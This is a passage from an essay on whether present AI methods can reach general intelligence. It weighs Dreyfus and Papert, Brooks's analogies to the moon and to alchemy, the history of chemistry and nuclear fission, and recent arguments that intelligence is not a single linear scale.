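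Dreyfus illustrated the first of these with a bet on a horse race. A computer could weigh the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. The machine would never finish examining them all, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. He made a similar argument about language. The meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words, so a machine that has to fix every meaning exactly would go round in a circle.

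Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered these arguments with open contempt. (This was the same Papert who wrote about perceptrons with Minsky a year later.) On the horse race, he observed that human gamblers also miss decisive facts. Dreyfus was comparing the computer with an imaginary person who never did. On the circle of meanings, Papert offered a pair of equations:

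x + y = 101
x − y = 99

The values of x and y depend on each other, yet any schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Programs routinely handle quantities that are not yet determined. Papert called declaring a procedure impossible because one can't imagine how to carry it out the "unthinkable fallacy".

Papert's most important objection was about size. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert joked that Dreyfus recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The objection applies to the claim that a method can't supply the missing ingredient at any size, because its failure at one size is poor evidence of what it would do at a size a million times larger.

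Dreyfus also cited the field's record of disappointments, and wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program beat Dreyfus soundly. Papert thought the supposed stagnation was a sign of maturity. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later progress came from specialists in metals or mathematics who could not have built one. An outsider who asked each specialist for a better aeroplane would have concluded that the field had stopped advancing.

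Dreyfus came to agree that disappointments alone prove little. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about his 1972 book, he criticised an opponent of AI research for arguing only from failed predictions, since better programs might soon succeed. He said he had given reasons to expect the failures where they occurred. He was right to require such reasons, but his case then depends on the three missing abilities.

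Papert saw that the two sides disagree about where intelligence comes from. Some people think it comes from a special property of the brain, a view he called the faculty theory. Others, including Papert, think it comes from having a great deal of knowledge and well-defined ways of using it. On Papert's theory, a small program will look stupid even if its design is sound, because it knows so little, and the remedy is to make it bigger. But if the faculty theory is right, a machine could absorb every book ever printed and remain stupid. The ladder argument depends on something like the faculty theory, although the special property need not be mysterious and could be a learning method that nobody has invented yet.

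### What happened in the four areas

Dreyfus used the three abilities he described to sort intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how well computers would do in each, which made his claims easier to check than most AI critics' claims.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking up words in a dictionary, solving mazes by trial and error | Programmable | Ordinary programs do these things |
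| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Researchers solved checkers completely in 2007 |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult mathematical proofs | Programmable to a small extent | Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo at Go in 2016; AI systems now prove new theorems |
| Open-ended everyday activity | Translating, answering riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Totally intractable | Neural networks learned to do all of these, mostly since 2010 |

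Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He admitted that it differed from checkers only in degree, but said this became a difference in kind in practice because the number of possible continuations grew so fast. Papert took seven legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead therefore means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so even without shortcuts it could have covered all the chess sequences in under four seconds. It needed far more computing power than Dreyfus had considered, but none of the human abilities he thought necessary.

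Everyday activity is a better test of his theory. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus returned to the racetrack with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A gambler reads that the jockey's mother died yesterday and sees at once that this could affect the race. Taylor thought a computer would have to check the consequences of that fact and every other, such as the jockey's second cousin being elected dogcatcher. Given both facts, a current language model picks out the death immediately, without going through a list. Training has adjusted its weights so that a bereavement affects its predictions about a jockey much more than a cousin's election does.

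Dreyfus's opponents can point out that this happens on a digital computer. He had written that significant progress in these areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing model, but the progress came from a different sort of program instead. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, respond to a recent revival of interest in Dreyfus by listing things he thought impossible that machines now do. They use Papert's distinction between Turing barriers, which no finite machine can ever cross, and theory barriers, which exist only because nobody yet knows how to cross them. They argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers, and that people who take the errors of today's language models as signs of a permanent limit are making the same mistake.

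That criticism works against Dreyfus's 1965 argument but not against Brooks, who describes a theory barrier. In the moon analogy, rockets are possible, but someone still has to invent them.

Dreyfus's defenders can also point out that the method that succeeded was not the one he attacked. He was attacking the idea that programmers could capture intelligence in explicit rules and lists of facts, and that idea failed. The programs that Papert cited against him, which handled algebra problems, geometric analogies and drawings of blocks, never grew into anything general. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades entering millions of facts and rules by hand without producing the common sense Lenat was after. Dreyfus had also quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon imagined a computer that worked naturally with patterns and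 vague similarities, and whose individual components did not have simple, easily described functions. This describes a trained neural network quite well. Stager and Martinez themselves accept that Dreyfus was right about rule-following.

Hand-written rules could not lead to general intelligence, and their failure is the best historical evidence for the argument. It shows that an AI method can succeed early, attract most of the field's money and still not lead to the goal. But recognizing that a method won't work doesn't tell anyone how far away the goal is. Dreyfus was right about the rules but badly underestimated what digital computers would do. Papert was right about the computers, though he helped turn the field away from the neural networks that eventually proved it.

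When neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus were cautious about whether their argument applied to them. They thought networks might vindicate the philosophers who held that people act intelligently without any theory of the world, or might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Critics complained that networks were poor at solving problems step by step, and supporters replied that they would manage it eventually. To the brothers, this reply sounded too much like the promises made by researchers who wrote rule-based programs. The supporters turned out to be right, although it took more than thirty years, and step-by-step reasoning is now one of the main strengths of the leading models.

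The brothers had a deeper worry about how a network generalises from its examples. Any set of examples fits many different rules, though people mostly agree on which are sensible. A network might learn a different rule that fits its training just as well, and nobody would notice until it was used in a new situation. They suspected that a machine might need something like a human body, with human needs and vulnerabilities, before it would generalise as people do. The success of language models makes it much less likely that a body is needed for anything people can learn from text, but the worry about new situations remains.

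### Whether it is still the same ladder

Brooks makes his prediction about "our basic architecture", however much people improve it over the next hundred years. How much the prediction rules out depends on what counts as the basic architecture. The leading systems of 2026 are still many-layered networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights, so in that broad sense his prediction applies to them. But their developers have added reinforcement learning, written intermediate steps and tools to a network that once only predicted text. A critic who said in 2020 that text prediction alone would never do the work of a programmer could claim to have been right, though not one who said this of all neural networks.

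The prediction that today's methods cannot reach general intelligence is worth testing only if the critic says in advance which changes would count as a new method, as Goertzel did in 2023. Otherwise, the critic can decide afterwards whether a success disproves the prediction. For example, if a future network reached general intelligence with the help of a new way of learning, Brooks could call that a new method while his opponents called it an improvement to an existing one, and nothing about the machine would show who was right.

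Some advances in AI have meant starting again, while others have built on existing methods. The change from hand-written rules to neural networks was largely a fresh start. The early success of the rules delayed it, and by 1970 neural network research had shrunk to a few poorly funded efforts. Changes since GPT-3 have mostly built on existing methods. The moon programme combined old and new technology. Rockets needed their own theory and engines, but aircraft manufacturers (Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas) built the three stages of the Saturn V. Brooks acknowledges that aircraft and rocket technology overlap.

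A reader who commented under Brooks's essay objected to a different part of the analogy. Only empty space lies between the Earth and the moon, but the reader expected many interesting stages between today's AI and human-level AI, which would be useful in themselves and would reveal more about what a mind is. In the reader's view, ignoring these stages treats the mind as something that has to arrive all at once or not at all, as if it depended on a magic spark. The reader preferred a comparison with the synthesis of organic molecules. People once thought these molecules required a vital force, and chemists then learned to make them piece by piece.

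The objection is strong because the intermediate stages have appeared. Systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems each do part of what a human mind does. They also give researchers something to study, whereas climbing a tree teaches nothing about reaching the moon. But a useful stage can still be a dead end, as were the rule-based programs that companies bought in the 1980s. The same reader saw that useful products could both do harm, by encouraging people to keep extending methods that cannot reach general intelligence, and do good, by paying for components of a system that eventually will. Goertzel doubts that language models can become general by themselves, but thinks they could be such components. If he is right, work on them is bringing general intelligence nearer, even though they will never reach it on their own.

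## The view that it may take centuries, as chemistry did

Brooks's second argument, which doesn't depend on his moon analogy, is that some things just take a long time. He made it in July 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. People had by then been working on AI under that name for 62 years, and he expected human-level AI to need hundreds more. He gave four examples. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but nobody detected one until 2015, although the physicist Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967. Controlled nuclear fusion had been described as forty years away for more than sixty years. Chemistry took millennia, even though turning lead into gold would have made people rich. Computer scientists had spent 47 years on the P versus NP problem, which requires only thought, not equipment, and asks whether a computer can quickly solve every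 puzzle whose solution it can quickly check.

Brooks had a hunch that human-level AI was a harder problem than gravitational waves, fusion or even chemistry. In a lecture at Oxford that November, Brooks (2018) was less definite. He said that people might be thinking about the problem in the wrong way, that it might take someone 150 years to find the right way, and that "We do not know how long it will take." He also wondered whether humans are clever enough to build their own equal, since nobody expects dolphins to build a robot dolphin.

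Brooks's examples look a little less discouraging when examined closely. He wrote that people had looked for gravitational waves for 99 years, but Joseph Weber built the first detectors in the 1960s, so the search itself took about fifty. Fusion has advanced since 2018. In December 2022 a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it, though that is still a long way from a power station. P versus NP remains open, although AI systems settled several other long-open mathematical problems in 2026. Even with these corrections, Brooks's basic point holds. Able people with money and a sound approach can still need many decades to reach a goal, and general AI could be such a goal.

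### A long job and the wrong job

Dreyfus had used alchemy to make a different point. His alchemist was working at the wrong level, on mixtures and reactions, so more time would not have helped. Brooks is talking about how long the work will take, and he allows that people may be on the right track and still need centuries, in which case more researchers and bigger computers should shorten the wait.

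The failure to make gold is better evidence for Dreyfus. An atom is gold if its nucleus contains 79 protons, and lead if it contains 82. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons outside the nucleus but do not change the number of protons. A furnace at 1,500°C gives each particle about 0.15 electronvolts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. Knocking one proton out of a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts, some fifty million times as much, so the alchemists would not have made gold with the same furnace even in another thousand years.

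### How long chemistry took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 300 | Zosimos of Panopolis, in Egypt, writes in Greek about distillation and changing metals |
| 8th to 10th centuries | Arabic authors writing under the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan explain metals as combinations of sulphur and mercury |
| 1661 | Robert Boyle disputes the accepted lists of elements in *The Sceptical Chymist* |
| 1789 | Antoine Lavoisier lists 33 substances that chemists could not break down further |
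| 1808 | John Dalton proposes that each element has its own kind of atom, with its own weight |
| 1869 | Dmitri Mendeleev arranges the known elements in a periodic table |
| 1919 | Ernest Rutherford reports breaking up the nitrogen nucleus |
| 1940 | Physicists at Harvard make gold from mercury |
| 2025 | Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, report measuring the conversion of lead into gold |

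Rutherford fired alpha particles (helium nuclei) through nitrogen and saw flashes, caused by protons, on a screen too far away for the alpha particles to reach. He thought the nitrogen nucleus had broken apart, but in 1925 Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 tracks and found eight collisions in which the nucleus had absorbed the alpha particle and ejected a proton. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, gives the arithmetic. A nitrogen nucleus of mass 14 and charge 7 gains mass 4 and charge 2 from the alpha particle, then loses mass 1 and charge 1 with the proton, leaving a form of oxygen with mass 17 and charge 8.

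*Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) reports that the Harvard physicists made their gold by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. At CERN, lead nuclei pass so close together at nearly the speed of light that the electromagnetic pulse can knock three protons out of one, turning it into gold. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that this produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, or 29 trillionths of a gram. At that rate, making enough gold for a five-gram ring would take about 700 billion years. The gold also breaks up almost at once, and Jowett adds that the purified lead costs more than gold. Brooks was right that nobody can turn lead into gold in any meaningful way.

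How long transmutation took depends on the starting point. About 1,640 years passed between Zosimos and the Harvard experiment. Rutherford's nitrogen experiment came 130 years after Lavoisier's list, but only 23 years after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Any comparison with AI therefore depends on which stage AI has reached. The wait could be very long if the field's founders in 1956 were like Zosimos, but general AI is already overdue if they were like the physicists of 1896.

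The end point is also hard to define. Brooks notes that people still make new discoveries in chemistry. But chemists were useful long before they understood much, and an industry grew up around dyes and fertilisers in the nineteenth century while they were still arguing about whether atoms were real. Building a general AI would not require AI research to be finished either.

### What the alchemists passed on

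In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks wrote that Newton was never able to sort out chemistry from alchemy. Historians now doubt that the two were separate subjects at the time. *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World* (Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman, 2014) uses the old spelling "chymistry" for the single field that existed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Its practitioners made medicines, refined metals and tried to make gold, and they did serious experiments in all three areas. As late as 1954, the historian A. R. Hall wrote that the "theoretical contribution of alchemy to science was very small", a judgement that William Newman and Lawrence Principe have since done much to overturn. A review of their book *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2004) credits them with correcting the belief in a radical break between alchemy and chemistry in the seventeenth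 century.

Much of the alchemists' laboratory craft passed into chemistry. Discover lists alloys, acids, pigments and distillation apparatus among their achievements, and describes how Newman and Principe replicated alchemists' glassware. Principe concluded that the strange texts and pictures "encode real chemical processes that their authors carried out", as Bookforum (2013) reports. Some of the alchemists' ideas survived too. According to Eddy and his co-authors, alchemists were separating apparently perfect mixtures and recovering the ingredients centuries before Lavoisier. This led them to treat some substances as indivisible in practice, which is close to how Lavoisier later defined an element.

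Rutherford depended on this inheritance. His alpha particles came from a decay product of radium, which Marie Curie had obtained by dissolving and crystallising tonnes of ore, using separation methods that chemists had been refining since the alchemists' day. Dreyfus was right that no retort would produce gold, but his advice to leave the retorts was too simple, because the people who found out what metals consist of needed a laboratory tradition that the search for gold had helped to fund. This history offers a precedent for Goertzel's suggestion that language models may become components of a later design, although in chemistry the process took centuries.

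### What slowed chemistry down

The alchemists were few, and many worked alone or for a single patron. The first scientific journals did not appear until 1665. AI research is far larger. Its best-known conference, now called NeurIPS, received about 3,200 papers in 2017 and more than 21,000 in 2025. If progress depends more on hours of skilled work than on calendar years, AI researchers may do as much in a few years as the alchemists did in centuries.

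Alchemists were also secretive. They hid their recipes in allegory and wordplay, and Newton left roughly a million words on alchemy among his papers, by an estimate quoted in New Savanna (2022). What one alchemist learned could easily be lost when he died. AI companies have become more secretive too, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method. But their secrets don't last long. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the training details. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results.

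Poor instruments also held chemists back. Until the eighteenth century they could not collect gases properly, so whenever they burned something they lost track of part of it. Lavoisier could compare the weights before and after because he had good balances and sealed apparatus. AI researchers are well equipped to examine their systems, since they can read every parameter in a network, copy the network exactly and repeat an experiment thousands of times. They are much worse at measuring the general intelligence they want to produce. METR, for example, has had difficulty finding tasks hard enough to test the latest models.

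The lack of a theory of elements probably did the most harm, because it made the goal look reasonable. If metals are combinations of sulphur and mercury, then adjusting the proportions ought to turn one into another. An alchemist could also mistake brass, a yellow metal made by heating copper with zinc ore and charcoal, for a first step toward gold. An assayer could show that the brass was not gold, but without knowing what an element was, nobody could prove that improving the brass would never produce gold.

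AI researchers have no agreed theory of general intelligence either, so they can't be certain which of their gains are like the alchemists' yellowing of copper. That produced brass, which looks like gold but isn't even partly gold. But a language model that finds the fault in an unfamiliar program has really found it, so its makers have at least some of what they are looking for.

### Rahimi, LeCun and working without a theory

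AI researchers have argued over whether their own field resembles alchemy. Synced (2017) reported that Ali Rahimi of Google told the audience at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in December 2017 that "Machine learning has become alchemy." He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft has also called the work "not a science but a kind of alchemy".

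Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the word "alchemy" insulting and the message wrong, arguing that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before the aerodynamics of flight. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they become important in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, when nobody could prove that training would succeed.

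Rahimi conceded more in *Response to Yann LeCun* than in his speech. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they "speed us up", and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted people who were gifted at building networks to pass on what they knew through simple experiments and theorems, so that newcomers could reach their level. This is closer to a complaint about secrecy and craft than to a claim that the field could not advance.

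LeCun was right that the steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. But Newcomen's engine, though wasteful, already worked, so engineers could improve it by trial and error. Alchemists improved their acids and alloys in the same way but got no closer to making gold. Nor could anyone in 1850 have built a nuclear reactor by trial and error. LeCun's examples show that people can make a lot of progress without a theory once they have something that partly works, and language models have since become another good example. But his examples don't show that trial and error will achieve every goal.

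A field can also speed up once it has a theory, so its earlier pace can be a very poor guide to its future. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. For centuries, people devised ciphers by ingenuity and others broke them. Shannon published a mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line, and a practical system for sending strangers encrypted messages followed within about a year.

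### Nuclear energy in 1933

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) gives the wording from the next day's *Times*. In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and then realised that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this idea to 12 September and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

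Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, firing protons at atoms. A proton accelerated through 250,000 volts could split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million electronvolts, nearly seventy times its own energy. But only about one proton in a billion did so, and the apparatus returned less than a ten-millionth of the energy put into the beam. Szilard's idea, which no graph of improvements in proton beams would have predicted, made this low hit rate irrelevant. If every split nucleus releases two neutrons and each of these splits another nucleus, the number of nuclei split doubles with each generation. After 80 doublings it is 2^80, or about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

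People who expect general AI soon like this story, but it is a less clear case of an expert's blunder than they tend to suggest. In one account of the speech, Rutherford limited his remark to the means and knowledge of the time, while in another he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. Backreaction also cites the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford saw the possibilities of the neutron and played them down because he dreaded the weapon that might follow.

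Szilard's insight was not enough. He first hoped to use beryllium, which proved unsuitable. The chain reaction had to wait until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium splits, which almost nobody had expected. Even then, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi, when pressed, called it a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 percent. Less than four years later, he was in charge of the first reactor. His estimate was not exactly a mistake, since unlikely things do happen, and it served him better than ruling out a chain reaction would have.

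Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In his Oxford lecture, Brooks mentioned Lord Kelvin's doubts about flying machines and explained that the Wrights succeeded because they saw the importance of controlling the shape of the wing. He suggested that AI researchers may be missing a comparably important idea. That is quite possible, but the Wrights found theirs within a few years of taking up the problem.

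### How the choice of examples decides the answer

People who reason from fusion and chemistry will expect general AI to take centuries, while those who start with Szilard and the Wrights will expect a surprise. In both cases the examples are familiar because of how long they took, so they naturally support the conclusion.

This effect can be strong. Suppose researchers take up ten new problems every decade, of which nine take five years each to solve and one takes 200. At any moment there are about 4.5 quick problems open (0.9 a year for five years) and 20 slow ones (0.1 a year for 200 years). More than 80% of the open problems are slow, even though only a tenth of all problems are. Someone who looks at famous unsolved problems will therefore get the impression that most problems take centuries.

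Selection also works in the opposite direction, because people remember pessimists who were wrong more than those who were right. Rutherford's remark is often retold because it was proved wrong so quickly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. The people who doubted him were right, but few people mention them.

The seventy years already spent on general AI lend some support to Brooks's view, since they show that it isn't a quick problem. But we can't tell from them whether it will take 75 years or 500. A fair average of how long such problems take would require a list of goals chosen without looking at the outcomes, which is what forecasters try to use when they calculate base rates.

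Even when two problems are closely related, the time it took to solve one is an unreliable guide to how long the other will take. Fission and fusion belong to the same branch of physics, both were pursued as sources of power, and bombs proved that both could release enormous energy. Fission took nine years to go from Szilard's idea to a reactor, but more than seventy years of work on fusion have not produced a power station. The difference comes from a physical detail. Neutrons have no electric charge and can enter a nucleus at room temperature, but the nuclei in a fusion reactor repel each other, and most designs have to heat them to more than 100 million degrees. Nobody yet knows which details will have a similar effect on how long general AI takes.

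The obstacles that Brooks described at Oxford are a more direct test, because they concern AI itself. One was common sense, which John McCarthy had first written a paper about in 1958. Brooks gave the example of a sentence in which a truck passes a bus because "it" was going so fast. "It" is the truck, but would be the bus if "fast" were changed to "slow". He said that people answer such questions by imagining the scene, which no system could do, and that no system could understand a short program that he could understand at a glance. Within about two years, language models were getting about 90% of these pronoun puzzles right, and current systems write and debug long programs.

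Another obstacle Brooks named, the clumsiness of robots, has been much more persistent. He showed a picture of a 1978 Stanford robot gripper next to the one his own company had been selling in 2018, and they were practically the same. Robots have improved since then, but they are still far clumsier than people. Nobody in 2018 could have predicted from the problems' ages that the sixty-year-old one would be overcome in a few years and the forty-year-old one would not.

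## The view that there is no single gap to close

The three views so far differ on how far away general intelligence is and whether present methods lead there, but they all assume that such a distance exists. Even Brooks, who compares AI researchers to people trying to reach the moon by building aeroplanes instead of rockets, treats the goal as a definite though unknown distance away. If that assumption is right, people could in principle rank any two machines by how close they are to general intelligence.

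In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model of intelligence and argue against it, building on earlier criticism by the philosopher Susan Schneider. They find the model in two of the best-known books on the subject. Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would keep becoming less narrow until it was as flexible as a person. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a machine that rises to the human level, then to the combined level of all humanity, and then far beyond. Predictions of exponential growth in intelligence also depend on the model, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity.

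### How the weights decide the ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The more kinds of goal and environment a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. Anyone can make up a scale and get a precise score, but an equally reasonable scale can give a very different one.

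Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 at writing software and 30 at remembering what it learned last month, while system B scores 60 and 70. Their overall scores depend on how the weight is divided between software and memory.

| Weight on software | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54 | 66 | B |
| 50% | 60 | 65 | B |
| 60% | 66 | 64 | A |
| 70% | 72 | 63 | A |

The order changes when software's weight passes four sevenths, or about 57%, and we can't determine from the two systems whether that weight should be 50% or 60%. Someone who thinks a mind is only as good as its weakest ability would ignore the weights and compare only the lowest scores, which puts B ahead by 60 to 30.

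Hendrycks and colleagues' scale has the same problem. It weights ten abilities equally, and GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with a zero for long-term memory storage. Leaving that ability out would raise the score to 63%, and tripling its weight at the expense of the other nine would lower it to 44%, without any change in the model.

Progress can still be real. A system C that scored 95 at software and 75 at memory would beat both A and B under any weighting. Today's leading models similarly beat GPT-3 at practically everything. The weights matter only when each system is better at something, as is the case when people compare a machine with a human being.

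Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. People have repeatedly changed this standard, for example by deciding that chess was a weaker sign of intelligence once machines could play it. It also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. We learn languages easily, but we are poor at abstract logic and can keep very little in mind at once. Nobody proposes apes as the benchmark, though they presumably have general intelligence too.

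One reply is that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, so psychologists can summarise the results in one number without losing much information. This is also true to some extent of language models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single underlying factor accounted for most of the differences between models' scores on standard benchmarks. A single scale is therefore a fair approximation for such models. But their developers train them in similar ways on similar text, and the same scale may not fit systems built differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests. A high score may go with broader abilities in humans, but the link may not hold for other systems. Language models that score above the human average still can't do many things that people with the same score can.

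Chen disagrees with them about whether a common measure is possible. He borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of an everyday word should be judged by how satisfactory it is, rather than as right or wrong. The definition should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact and simple, and help scientists discover general laws. Zoologists, for example, improved on the everyday word "fish" by excluding whales. Chen proposes that intelligence consists of predicting the future accurately and being able to benefit from the predictions.

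The proposal is reasonable, but it still needs weights. If one system predicts protein structures and another predicts a toddler's moods, someone has to decide how much each prediction counts. Carnap's main example also favours the other side. He concluded that people used "probability" for two different ideas, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could easily be another such word, covering more than two ideas.

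### Why brilliance and obvious mistakes go together

On a strictly linear model, tasks have a fixed order of difficulty, and a system can do every task up to its own level and none above it. One failure at an easy task would then show that a system is far below us, and one success at a very hard task would show that it can do every easier task.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect neither inference to work for AI. Human abilities evolved for finding food, moving around and dealing with other people, while developers train a network on text or images, and it processes information very differently. Different tasks will be easy for such a system, so it should sometimes make mistakes that no person would make, even in subjects where it is better than any person. They call this "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of people. "Strange" refers to how much a mind differs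 from ours, not how good it is.

Their main example is image recognition. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Critics concluded that such networks had never learned what the objects were. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed and tested a different explanation. They altered pictures in this way and labelled them with the network's mistakes, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance at recognising ordinary cats and dogs. The invisible patterns must therefore have contained real information about cats. The original network had been using evidence that people can't see, which made it accurate on ordinary pictures and easy to fool with altered ones.

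People have blind spots too, but nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics can't dismiss a system over one bizarre failure and that enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from one excellent score.

This argument could excuse any failure, so its proponents limit it to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. A system that fails at many different tasks requiring memory does have a problem with memory. A rare mistake can also matter a lot in practice, even if it reveals little about intelligence. For example, a hospital choosing a system to check prescriptions has to consider its worst errors, however well it performs otherwise.

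Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine superhuman skills with serious deficits. She points out that engineers would have to make them worse at some things to give them the abilities of a normal human. She concludes that people waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is next may never see one.

### Already here, impossible, or several rungs away

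People who doubt that there is a single gap have drawn very different conclusions. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

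Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. Musser counters that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects instead that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would learn better from much less reading, whereas present models have to take in most of the internet. Bach judges intelligence mainly by how efficiently a system learns, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge it mainly by the range of things a user can ask for, so they could agree completely about what the models do and still disagree about whether the models are generally intelligent.

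If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI arrived without most of the effects people expected. Their definition is usable, but it makes the arrival of AGI a much less important event.

LeCun, who has left Facebook's parent company since his exchange with Rahimi and started his own, takes nearly the opposite position. In July 2026 he said that the "G" in AGI is nonsense. His view is that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us because we can't imagine most of the problems we are unable to solve. In a public argument with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in December 2025, he supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different signals. A simple visual task gives a yes or no answer to each signal, so the number of possible tasks is

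2^(2^1,000,000)

A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different states. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible visual tasks has more than 300,000. The brain can therefore perform only a tiny fraction of those tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to do. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but the human brain can in principle learn an enormous range of things, including chess and aircraft design, which evolution never prepared it for. LeCun has a good case against the word "general", but changing the word would not settle when machines will be able to do what people do.

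Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer to talk about a ladder of generality. The lowest rung is machines built for a single calculation. The next rungs are programmable computers, then machine learning, which replaces some of the programming with examples, and then language models that a user can direct with a sentence. Each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. Nobody knows how many rungs remain, and researchers have thought before that they were close to the top. When programmable computers were new, some of the field's founders expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer.

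This ladder is also a line, but it measures how much effort a new task requires from people, which is easier to observe than intelligence and doesn't depend on comparing machines with humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI is a milestone. They expect no moment comparable to the first test of an atomic bomb, which nobody present could miss. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were nothing like a separate species. Their view doesn't depend on AI being unimpressive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them might have misunderstood that view.

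Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026), is mostly about what happens after a system exists. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit the pace more than the systems' abilities will. Narayanan gives software as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-specify work in between. This is evidence about AI's effects, so a critic could accept all of it and still think that one machine will soon match people at nearly everything.

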